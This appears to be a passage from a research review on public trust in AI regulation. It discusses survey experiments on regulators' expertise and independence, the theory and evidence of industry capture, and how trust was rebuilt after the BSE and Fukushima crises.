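Political culture can't explain the disagreement between these two experiments. Fairbrother and colleagues found that distrust made people more sensitive to cost in Germany too, in the same year and with the same polling company.

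The information explanation is more plausible, and the researchers don't discuss another possible one. Every German proposal included some kind of environmental tax and higher costs in 10, 20 or 30 years. If distrustful people object to paying at all, they would object equally to both proposals in a pair, and the comparison wouldn't show it. Fairbrother and colleagues could detect this objection because they compared policies with and without a stated cost. The one clear cost effect in the German experiment was that distrustful people disliked price rises more, which agrees with Fairbrother and colleagues' results.

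Under either explanation, distrust would probably reduce support for AI rules most when people first hear that a rule will require some sacrifice from them and know little else about it. Distrust may matter less once they are comparing detailed proposals.

Both experiments test whether trust changes the effect of cost on support, not the first hypothesis, which is that trust changes the effect of concern. Devine and colleagues did repeat their analysis among people who thought climate change was unimportant or a hoax, and trust made little difference among them either.

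### Experiments on AI oversight

Experiments are a small part of research on public opinion about AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications and found that 12.4% used survey experiments, while nearly 60% used ordinary surveys. Few of the experiments vary the regulator. The seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg compared governments with technology firms as rule-makers, but did not vary how a public regulator is set up.

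Two recent experiments vary how regulators are designed. Rozas and Pérez-Durán, in *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, asked 1,200 people in Spain to judge imaginary EU agencies for AI. The agencies differed in how member states were represented, which outside groups took part, whether decisions were binding, and who sat on the management board and on a committee that reviews ethical questions. Leidorf-Tidå and König (2026), in *Designing for trust*, describe a similar experiment in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden that varies which outside groups are involved in regulation and to what degree. Neither abstract gives results.

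A poll provides some indirect evidence. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% of 2,000 American adults rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. But when asked in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, people most often chose "none of the above". Partnerships between countries, or between government and business, were more popular than the US government or private firms alone.

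People who thought oversight more important were also more likely to name a public body they trusted to provide it, particularly an international one. The published coefficients imply that a person who rated the importance of oversight at 10 had about 2.8 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" as an otherwise similar person who rated it at 5, and about 1.7 times the odds of choosing the US government. The odds of choosing private firms were about 40% lower. This is only a correlation, and respondents were asked who should *operate* AI systems, which is not quite the same as asking who should regulate them.

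In an earlier experiment, conducted in Belgium in 2023, researchers gave people general information about ethical AI, and it hardly changed their trust in government AI projects. This suggests that a regulator would gain little from announcing that it follows ethical principles, although the result applies only loosely to regulators because those projects involve the government using AI rather than regulating it.

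### A regulator's expertise, record and independence

The experiments that test a regulator's own qualities and report results come from research on food. Two of them concern the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which gives the EU scientific advice on food risks. EFSA resembles a possible AI regulator in that it is technical, unelected and unfamiliar to most people.

*Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies* (Rimkutė and Mazepus, 2025) reports a June 2022 survey of 1,476 Dutch people about the European Food Safety Authority's assessment of glyphosate, a weedkiller that some people fear causes cancer. Some participants read that the agency had used scientific experts, high-quality data and rigorous methods. Separately, some read that it had a good or a bad record of performance, legal conduct and ethics. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether the assessment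 was reasonable, whether they accepted the recommendation and whether they trusted the agency. The table shows the average of the three answers.

| What people read about the agency's record | Nothing about expertise | Information about expertise | Gain from expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.03 | 4.74 | 0.71 |
| Good record | 4.28 | 4.74 | 0.46 |
| Bad record | 2.74 | 3.72 | 0.98 |

Information about expertise raised legitimacy by about half a standard deviation overall. A bad record lowered legitimacy by 0.8 standard deviations, while a good record had almost no effect compared with no information. A bad reputation therefore seems to affect an agency's legitimacy much more than a good one does.

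Rimkutė and Mazepus conclude that expertise protects an agency against a bad reputation, but it removed only about a fifth of the damage. A bad record lowered the agency's score by 1.29 points when people read nothing about its expertise and by 1.02 points when they did. An expert agency with a bad record still scored lower (3.72) than an agency whose expertise and record people had read nothing about (4.03).

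Expertise worked about equally well on supporters and opponents of glyphosate, which suggests that people who already oppose a product will still listen to evidence that its regulator is competent. But a bad record did less damage among supporters (0.53 points) than among opponents (1.01) or people with no firm view (1.34). Supporters may have forgiven the agency because they liked its advice.

Mazepus and Rimkutė (2026) tested independence in a second experiment, reported in *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy*, and their results cast doubt on the idea that independence alone will make a regulator credible. They told 1,519 people in Slovakia and Finland about EFSA's advice on storing aged meat. In the scenario, the national parliament pressed the agency to change its advice. Half of the participants read that the agency refused, and the other half read that it gave in.

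Whether the agency resisted political pressure or gave in made no detectable difference to its perceived legitimacy. People did notice the difference in behavior, since they rated the agency as more independent when it resisted. Mazepus and Rimkutė suggest that opposing reactions cancel out. Resistance may lead some people to trust the agency's honesty more, while others may question its right to decide because they see an unelected foreign body ignoring their parliament.

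The quarrel itself may have reduced the agency's legitimacy more than the agency's response to it did. In an unplanned comparison, legitimacy averaged 4.64 when the text mentioned no political pressure and 4.20 when it described the agency resisting such pressure.

Two other messages raised legitimacy slightly. Endorsement of the advice by bodies such as the World Health Organization added 0.20 points compared with no information about competence, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for country. Random assignment should make that control almost irrelevant, so the result is fragile. The other message was a statement in which the agency expressed care for consumers and their families. Everyone read it after already answering the same questions once, so part of the rise could come from answering them twice.

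Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, in *Independent agencies, credible policies?*, note that little evidence supports the common assumption that independence makes an agency's decisions more credible. Soon after the first COVID-19 vaccine was approved, they tested this assumption by varying what about 5,000 people in four EU countries read about the European Medicines Agency's independence. In a separate study of food regulation, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc propose that interested parties also judge an agency by whether its decisions match their existing beliefs.

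*What drives trust in regulatory agencies?* reports an experiment with politicians, officials and representatives of business and interest groups. Their trust in a regulator depended strongly on whether it performed well, and less on whether it was a national or an EU body. Ordinary citizens know far less about regulators, so they may react differently.

The best evidence here on citizen participation comes from the German climate experiment. People chose proposals by randomly selected members of the public 48% of the time, compared with 53% for proposals by an expert panel. Distrustful people were slightly keener on the citizens' proposals than trusting people were, but the difference could be due to chance. This counts against the idea that a citizens' panel would by itself win over people who distrust the state, though advising on one policy is different from having a permanent role in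 a regulator.

Among the experiments with results, none varied who appoints a regulator's leaders or whether industry funds the regulator. The food studies also didn't report whether people who distrust their government react differently from everyone else, which is what someone designing an AI regulator would most want to know.

### From hypothetical choices to real regulators

The Dutch experiment, in which participants read a description of an agency's bad record, is the closest of these to a scandal. It probably gets the direction of the effect right, but a real scandal could do more or less damage than the 0.8 standard deviations found there. The survey presented the description as fact, made participants pay attention to it, and collected their answers within minutes. In a real scandal, the agency would defend itself, politicians would take sides, and some people would hear about it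 for months while others missed it. The experiment also doesn't show how long the damage would last.

Two-thirds of the Dutch participants disagreed that they knew EFSA well, so a few sentences could easily change their opinion of it. A new AI regulator would also be unfamiliar at first, so the results may apply more to its first year than to how people would treat it after a decade of decisions.

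Some evidence about costly decisions comes from outside surveys. Fairbrother and colleagues argue that polls overstate support for climate policies because they rarely mention costs, while opponents in a real debate mention them constantly. They point to the *gilets jaunes* protesters in France, who fought a fuel tax increase but didn't generally reject climate science, and to voters in the US state of Washington who rejected a proposed carbon tax. Their own survey provides weaker evidence, since support for a ban on inefficient appliances fell only slightly when they mentioned higher prices.

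Most polls on AI have the same weakness. Even Quinnipiac's question, which mentioned slower development, named no obvious cost to the person answering.

In the four-country survey, people were noticeably more favourable to a fossil fuel tax when the text said that the government would compensate for it. But when Canada and Switzerland returned money from carbon pricing to the public, this did little or nothing to make the policy more acceptable, according to research cited by Fairbrother and colleagues. One likely reason is that survey respondents can take the compensation for granted, while taxpayers have to notice it and believe that it will last. An AI regulator that promised to be expert and independent would face the same difficulty, especially among people who distrust the government making the promise.

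## Fear that industry will control the regulator

People who distrust AI companies have a reason to want a regulator. But if they expect the companies to control it, the same distrust becomes a reason to oppose it, or to demand one that companies can't control. There is good evidence that AI companies try to shape policy, but much less that they have captured it. Evidence on whether the public expects capture, and whether this lowers support for a regulator, is mostly indirect.

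### The theory of capture

The economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves their interests. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", but people now closely associate the article with that idea.

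Firms might want regulation because the state, unlike them, can coerce people. An industry could ask for a subsidy instead, but subsidies attract new firms that want a share. Established firms therefore tend to prefer rules that keep rivals out. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler argued that voters tolerate regulation that favours an industry, even though they far outnumber its members, because the gains are concentrated and the costs are spread thinly. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year at the time, or about $25 for each of roughly 200 million people. That was too little to make it worth studying oil policy, let alone organising against it, while the oil industry had billions at stake. Voters also couldn't vote on the quotas alone, because an election covers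 many issues. A politician who opposed the quotas would therefore have won few votes and made a powerful enemy. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that compact groups of producers organise more successfully than scattered consumers.

Stigler's own tests gave mixed results. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which competed with railways mainly over short distances. The limits were stricter where the average rail journey was short, and looser where farmers had many trucks or the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation in states' limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result for rail journeys suggests that railways influenced the limits. But heavy trucks damage poor roads, so officials who cared only about the public might also have set stricter limits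 where roads were bad. In a second test, Stigler tried to predict when states began to license 11 occupations, and only nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant.

Later economists paid more attention to what happens inside an agency. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models in which politicians rely on an agency to oversee a firm that knows more than either of them. If the agency learns that the firm could afford to charge less, the firm gains from the agency's silence, and politicians can't easily tell whether the agency is hiding something or doesn't know. The same problem could arise with AI if an agency learned that a model had failed a safety test.

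De Chiara and Schwarz show in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a firm may do better to offer regulators the prospect of a well-paid job than to bribe them for this silence. Hiring is public, so current regulators can see that the firm rewards people who treated it well. Nobody needs to make an explicit agreement, which makes the practice hard to prohibit. Researchers have been slow to produce evidence on how much these job moves matter. An older Chicago Booth article noted that critics relied largely on anecdotes, although researchers were beginning to collect data.

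Regulators may also favour an industry without expecting any reward, because they have come to share the views of people who work in it. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. These regulators believe they are serving the public, so looking for corruption won't reveal the problem.

### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, agree that capture is a real threat but think people diagnose it far too readily. They object in particular to Stigler's method of inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects. Most regulations leave somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find some.

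Large firms can gain even from a rule that protects the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the US requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, which large firms can afford to meet much more easily than small ones. A licensing law for AI would probably have a similar effect. Evidence that the law favoured Google or OpenAI would not be enough to show that they had captured the regulator.

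To claim capture, Carpenter and Moss think a researcher should show three things:

- what the public interest is in this case, defined clearly enough that others could prove the definition wrong
- that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's
- that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Some well-known evidence of capture falls short of this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that railways captured the commission, but Olney was only making a prediction. Another example is the US radio regulator's refusal in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasters, which many people attribute to pressure from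 existing stations. According to Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, there is no evidence of improper pressure, and every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision.

Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that such a demanding standard will miss some real cases of capture. It is especially likely to miss cultural capture, because friendships and shared assumptions leave few written records. Failing to prove capture therefore doesn't show that an agency is independent.

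Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture is a matter of degree. Suppose a regulation brings benefits worth 10 and costs 4 to run and comply with. If industry influence reduces its value by 3, its net value is still 3. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, because the public is better off with the regulation than without it. If industry influence reduces its value by 7, its net value is −1. This is strong capture, and the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or started again. They suspect that strong capture is rare. If they are right, someone can believe that companies have too much influence over an agency and still have good reason to support it.

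### How AI companies try to influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed account of AI companies' influence on US policy. It draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. They asked interviewees which channels of influence mattered most.

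| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Argue that regulation would cost the US its lead over China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby officials at private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund university research and supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold details of how they train their models |
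| Status | 7 | Present their own engineers as the only people who understand AI |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence how journalists cover AI |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy. They worried more about companies securing weak rules or none than about companies using strict rules to keep out competitors, the strategy Stigler would have predicted. Only three mentioned how AI policy affects competition. One of them thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter in an industry where training a model can cost a billion dollars.

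These counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how well it works. Wei and colleagues found the experts through lists, web searches and referrals, so a different group might have ranked the channels differently. The interviews show how hard it would be to meet Carpenter and Moss's first requirement, a clear definition of the public interest. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

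The number of lobbyists working on AI in the US rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen cited by Wei and colleagues. In the EU, 77% of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held about AI in 2023 were with industry.

AI investors and executives also spend money on elections. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would donate to candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One of the experts said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. More recently, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a super PAC, a type of US political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. The super PAC has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies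 that favour the industry, according to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026).

Birhane and colleagues also tried to count reports of capture in the news. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to exaggerating what AI can do, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. But the total depends heavily on how they chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles experts had collected, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles the researchers found through a systematic search. Moves between government and industry appeared in 24% of the first group and 5% of the second.

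Deciding what counts as a mechanism of capture was also difficult. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanisms in common for 35. The list includes breaking existing laws, which is serious but does not require influence over a regulator. Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency but say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

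One example shows how far the evidence on AI is from the proposed standard. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who became involved with the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. This is evidence of intent and action, but to demonstrate capture, a researcher would also have to show that the law moved away from the public interest and that the lobbying was an important reason.

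### What companies tell regulators in public

A study from November 2026 examined influence through public comments on proposed rules, a channel that leaves a written record. Before US agencies issue a rule, they generally have to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and consider them. Some scholars fear that companies use this process to bury officials in technical material that only the companies fully understand, a tactic known as information capture.

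Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of industry control in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
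|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and a university comment of the same length would cite nine or ten. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites.

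Many commenters cited their own organisation's work, but businesses were no more likely to do this than other groups. Just 38 commenters made 55% of these citations. Thirteen of them were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. That seems right for the volume of evidence. But trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the legal arguments to them.

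Companies that cite little evidence in their comments may still influence regulators by withholding information, since a company that wanted to keep regulators ignorant would have no reason to fill its comments with sources. Nine of the experts interviewed in 2024 mentioned companies controlling information, usually by holding it back, while only one mentioned companies flooding officials with it.

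The study measured the evidence that commenters supplied, not whether it changed any rules. Other studies disagree with each other about how much comments matter. Early ones found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence, but later ones found that businesses did. A study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Tran and colleagues also left out more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals, so their results are weak evidence of how ordinary people take part.

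### Does the public expect capture?

None of this research shows whether the public believes that companies control their regulators. Carpenter and Moss write that the widespread belief in capture "understandably weakens public trust in government". This is plausible, but they present no data linking the two.

In a Harris poll taken shortly after the 2007–2009 financial crisis, 69% of Americans wanted stricter regulation of banks and financial services, and 73% wanted stricter regulation of food safety. Commentators on the left and right were blaming captured regulators for the crisis at the time, but this evidently did not put most people off regulation. However, the poll's questions were about rules, and people who want stricter rules for banks may still think the existing agencies are useless.

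People can distrust both companies and government without believing that industry has captured the government. They may think, for example, that AI companies are greedy and Congress is incompetent. In the 2002 British survey, agreement that the government was too influenced by industry was almost unrelated to general trust in government, which suggests that the distinction matters. Pollsters who want to know whether people expect AI companies to control their regulator will therefore have to ask directly.

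*Political trust and public support for climate policy in Europe* provides the closest evidence on whether believing that industry will control a regulator lowers support for it. The study found that beliefs about politicians' competence predict support for climate policy, but beliefs about their integrity, including whether they are corrupt, don't. This held in all four countries studied and with alternative measures of competence and integrity. The researchers advise climate campaigners to address doubts about politicians' competence before fears of corruption. If the same holds for AI, a regulator would lose more support by appearing incompetent than by appearing to be controlled by industry.

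The wording of the questions might explain the result for integrity. In Fairbrother and colleagues' experiment on policy costs, the negatively worded questions about politicians' integrity gave different results from the other trust questions. The two studies share authors and countries, so they may well have used the same questions. If so, the lack of a relationship between integrity and support may reflect how people answer negatively worded questions more than how they judge policies.

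Competence may matter more for AI too. In the American survey by Bullock and colleagues, a measure that included belief in the government's power to regulate AI predicted support for restrictions better than trust alone. AI is also highly technical, and people may doubt that officials understand it.

However, a regulator's integrity may matter more for AI than for climate policy. A fuel tax has a published rate that applies to everyone. An AI regulator might have to decide whether a particular company's model is safe, using confidential information supplied by the company, which leaves much more room for favouritism. The European study's questions were also about politicians, not the officials who would make such decisions. Kulin and Johansson Sevä found that the effect of worry depended more on trust in the courts and police than on trust in politicians.

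Fear of industry control might also lead some people to reject a regulator and others to demand a stricter one. If the two reactions cancelled out, the effect of this fear would not show up in a survey.

Many of the people who understand advanced AI best work for the companies that build it. Recruiting them would make an agency more competent, but it would also give the public more reason to doubt its integrity and suspect capture by industry.

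### No powerful regulator, or a better protected one

Fear of capture can lead people to conclude that the government should not create a powerful AI regulator, because the more power an agency has, the more companies gain by controlling it. If companies controlled an agency that licensed AI developers, they could use it to keep out new competitors, which Stigler thought industries with enough political power would try to do.

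Groups other than AI companies might also try to control such an agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, the healthcare industry and many other established groups. They could press a central regulator to block useful products, even without corruption. The paper favours private governance, but *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which also proposes private regulators, warns that these regulators might help AI companies cheat on the government's goals.

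*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues for relying mainly on existing law, such as the law on fraud, contracts and liability for injuries. These laws apply to every industry, and courts adapt them to new technologies case by case. An AI company would find it harder to change negligence law in its favor, since that law also covers hospitals and carmakers, than to influence an agency that deals only with AI. Dickinson adds that lawmakers can't predict how a fast-moving technology will develop, so early rules are likely to be wrong and hard to change.

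One problem with this argument is that companies may want to have no powerful regulator. Moss and Carpenter think that industries now put more effort into weakening regulation than into using it against competitors, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared the same for AI. If companies persuaded the public to give up on a regulator because they would only capture it, they would avoid regulation without having to capture anything. Lawsuits also usually come after the damage, so they do little to reassure people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe.

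The other conclusion is that the regulator needs better protection from industry. Stigler's article supports this more than its reputation suggests. He ends by arguing that preaching to commissioners who favour the railways is pointless. To get a different commission, reformers would have to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than their services to the industry.

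Moss and Carpenter argue that some agencies resist capture better than others, so prevention must be possible. They list defences that agencies already use or could adopt, such as independent experts, court review and staff whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise within government, funding that doesn't depend on industry, and rules on ethics and transparency.

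But safeguards against industry influence may fail where that influence is hardest to see. Rules against payments won't stop officials from hoping for an industry job that nobody has offered them, or from sharing the industry's outlook. Companies can also lobby the politicians who set an agency's budget and powers. Even effective safeguards may not win public support. In an experiment by Mazepus and Rimkutė, people who were told that a food agency had resisted pressure from a national parliament did not see it as more legitimate. People might respond better to an agency that resisted companies, but the experiment didn't test this.

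A simple calculation with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose an independent regulator would prevent harm worth H at a cost of 4. A captured regulator would prevent no harm and leave society 9 worse off, because it costs money and protects established firms. If p is the probability of capture, the expected gain from creating the regulator is:

Gain = (1 − p)(H − 4) − 9p

When H is 10, this equals 6 − 15p, so the regulator is worth creating only if the probability of capture is below 40%.

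| Belief | Harm prevented (H) | Probability of capture (p) | Cost of protection | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10 | 50% | 0 | −1.5 |
| Protection works well | 10 | 20% | 1 | 2.0 |
| Protection hardly works | 10 | 45% | 1 | −1.75 |
| No protection, but AI is more dangerous | 15 | 50% | 0 | 1.0 |

If two people both think an unprotected regulator has a 50% chance of being captured by industry, but only one believes that protection against capture works, they should disagree about creating a protected regulator.

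The formula also shows how fear of capture could weaken the link between concern and support. Each extra unit of harm that a regulator could prevent adds 1 − p to the expected gain, or 0.8 if the probability of capture is 20% but 0.5 if it is 50%. As concern about AI grows, support for a regulator would therefore rise more slowly among people who expect capture, in line with the first hypothesis. But as the last row shows, someone who considers AI dangerous enough should want a regulator even if companies may well capture it.

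In polls, Americans preferred independent experts as AI regulators, and Britons preferred GM food regulators separate from government. This suggests that distrustful people want a more independent regulator, but the polls don't show how many would prefer no regulator at all.

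## Regulators of other technologies that lost public trust and tried to regain it

When people distrust a regulator because they think industry controls it, the obvious reform is to make it independent of industry. Governments have tried this, along with open meetings, new powers and new leaders, after failures in food safety, nuclear power, aviation and public health. Britain's Food Standards Agency (FSA) is the best example of high trust after a reform, though other changes probably helped. Japan separated nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion, but many people near one of its largest plants remain unconvinced. In the United States, trust in the main public health agency fell steeply after the government overhauled it in 2025.

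### Food safety in Britain after BSE

In 1986 scientists identified a new brain disease in British cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"). People feared that eating beef could give them a fatal human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. The government thought this very unlikely and spent years reassuring them. On 20 March 1996 it announced that BSE had probably spread to humans. According to Hansard (2000), the record of parliamentary debates, an official inquiry later concluded that the reassurance had been a mistake and that the public had felt betrayed.

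The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had the conflicting jobs of protecting consumers from unsafe food and promoting the farming and food industries. Pudephatt (1996), the director of a group campaigning for democratic reform, complained that the ministry waited two years before making BSE a notifiable disease and three before banning offal from the food chain. The article cites a September 1996 poll in which three in four people did not trust ministers or their advisory committees to tell the truth about beef. In a Consumers' Association survey that June, more than two-thirds suspected something close to regulatory capture, namely that the influence of food producers had led to a policy against consumers' interests.

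Confidence in a product is a poor guide to confidence in its regulator. Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999) reported a MORI poll in which 86% had confidence in the food they ate, although 54% were concerned about BSE and most did not trust the government to tell the truth about food safety. One reason may be that shoppers can't check for themselves how producers make their food. The Food Standards Agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* argues that they have little choice but to trust it.

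Philip James, a professor the government consulted on reform, described a widespread belief that "inappropriate political and industrial interests" determined decisions on food safety, according to Marketing Week's *A Grubby Business*. In January 1998 the agriculture minister, Jack Cunningham, told Parliament that a new agency would take over food safety while the ministry kept its role as sponsor of the food industry (Hansard, 1998). Independent commissioners would run the agency, which would answer to Parliament through health ministers and could publish its advice. It would take charge of meat inspection and could intervene on farms if the ministry's safeguards were too weak. When an opposition member asked what would stop "food faddists" from hijacking the agency, Cunningham replied that it had to be too independent for anyone, including the food industry, to hijack (Hansard, 1998).

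Britain's Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000 and decided food policy at board meetings that anyone could attend. Its first chairman, Krebs (2005), reports that 50 to 100 observers usually came and that another 1,800 watched one meeting online. The agency also admitted what it didn't know, such as whether BSE had infected sheep. Krebs thought this worked better than the old habit of announcing a decision and then defending it.

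### How far trust in British food regulation recovered

Surveys taken since the agency opened show more confidence than the polls of the 1990s, but their questions differ. The figures below for 2000 and 2002 come from the National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003), the 2010 figure from Atkinson's *Quarterly public attitudes tracker* (2010), and the 2012 figure from Food Safety News' *Food Safety Less of a Concern in UK Now Than Decade Ago* (2012). The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the agency's trust report, and the latest are from the Food Standards Agency's *Food and You 2* (2026).

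| Date | What the survey measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Confidence in the FSA's role in protecting health | 50% |
| 2002 | Confidence in the FSA's role in protecting health | 60% |
| March 2010 | Confidence in the FSA's role in protecting health | 63% |
| 2012 | Trust in the FSA to do its job | 64% |
| Late 2022 | Trust in the FSA, among people who know something about it | 78% |
| Mid-2023 | Trust in the FSA, among people who know something about it | 69% |
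| 2024, before the general election | Trust in the FSA, among people who know something about it | 69% |
| Summer 2025 | Trust in the FSA, among people who know something about it | 79% |

Small changes in wording can move these numbers a lot. Bryson and Purdon (2010), in *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker*, examined a drop in trust from about 60% to about 50% that appeared when the Food Standards Agency moved its trust question to a different survey. They thought the drop was mainly due to a change in the top of the scale, from "an organisation I trust" to "an organisation I trust completely". The added word may have changed measured trust about as much as the agency's first two years of work did. In 2025, another of the agency's surveys put trust at 63%, well below the 79% in the table.

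Some of the rise in confidence from 50% in 2000 to 60% in 2002 may have occurred because more people had heard of the agency. The share who had heard of it grew from 58% to 76% over the same period. Bryson and Purdon point out that people who hadn't heard of it mostly answered "neither" or "don't know", which lowered the confidence figure without indicating distrust. If none of them had expressed confidence, confidence among people who knew of the agency would have fallen from 86% (50/58) to 79% (60/76). That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that the ten-point rise doesn't prove that anyone came to trust the agency more.

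In 2002 only about a third of people thought the agency's information was independent and unbiased, while 28% thought it reflected the government's views and 23% the food industry's. Yet 60% were confident in the agency, so at least 27% must have been confident in it without considering its information independent. Independence may therefore matter less to the public than reformers expect, as Mazepus and Rimkutė's experiment also suggested.

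The agency met its target for reducing salmonella in chicken years early. The share of British-produced chickens on sale that carried salmonella fell from about 20% in 2000 to 5.8% by June 2001. The share of people concerned about BSE also fell, from 61% in 2000 to 45% in 2002, according to FeedNavigator's *Is food safety less of a worry now?* (2003). By March 2010 it was 16% in Atkinson's survey.

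But the epidemic in cattle was also dying out, and supermarkets were tightening control over their suppliers. In *Recuperating from BSE*, Wales, Harvey and Warde (2006) argue that the new agency and the growing power of retailers together helped Britain go from the source of Europe's worst food scare to the country with the highest reported trust in food safety. It's impossible to say how much taking food safety out of the agriculture ministry contributed, because nobody can observe a Britain that kept it there. Trust measured just after a scandal also tends to rise whatever the government does, because it starts unusually low.

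Some critics thought the agency had taken sides on GM and organic food. A 2005 review that the agency had requested was mostly favourable, but found that its position on these foods had reduced confidence in its judgement and independence, according to The Independent's *Food watchdog is 'biased against organic food', says its own review*. That finding came from interviews with politicians, companies and campaigners, so it doesn't show what the general public thought. But it suggests that moving a regulator out of the ministry responsible for the industry won't settle arguments about whose side it is on.

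The fall in trust from 78% to 69% in 2022–23 shows how national politics can affect trust even in an agency at arm's length from ministers. The agency's trust report notes that trust in government was also falling, amid heavy news coverage of misconduct in government. Most people who stopped saying they trusted the agency moved to "neither trust nor distrust", and outright distrust stayed low. Trust had recovered by 2025, after a change of government. However, confidence in the food supply chain also fell in 2022–23, from 76% to 68%, so concerns about food itself may have played a part.

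### Nuclear regulation in Japan after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate commission was supposed to double-check the agency's inspections, but the accident revealed that it had done only limited checking. Surveys found that the Japanese public lost trust in nuclear safety and regulation, while British attitudes to nuclear power hardly changed. This comparison suggests that news of a distant accident does not by itself destroy support for a technology, though the Japanese had also lived through the disaster.

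In September 2012 the government replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), attached to the environment ministry, which had no responsibility for promoting nuclear power. The new authority adopted a transparency policy on its first day, and reactors had to meet new safety standards before restarting.

Opinion of nuclear power then recovered slowly. In 2012, as the last reactors shut down, 70% of Japanese people thought the country should rely less on nuclear energy, according to the Pew Research Center's *Japanese Wary of Nuclear Energy*. Support for restarting reactors rose from 28% in 2013 to 51% in early 2026 in polls by the newspaper Asahi, according to National Herald's *Japan slowly returns to nuclear power 15 years after Fukushima disaster*. Much of this rise may have happened by 2022. A different pollster found 48.4% in favour in July 2022 and 44.7% in December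 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025).

These figures measure acceptance of reactors, which can rise without any change in trust in the NRA. A survey from around 2019 comes closer to separating the two. Respondents could choose from several statements about restarts, and 17.6% said they would approve of restarts once reactors had met the new standards, according to JAIF, a nuclear industry association. More people (26.6%) said Japan needed the restarts for a stable supply of electricity, and 50.3% said the public had not yet accepted them. The need for electricity thus seems to have persuaded more people than the new regulator's checks did.

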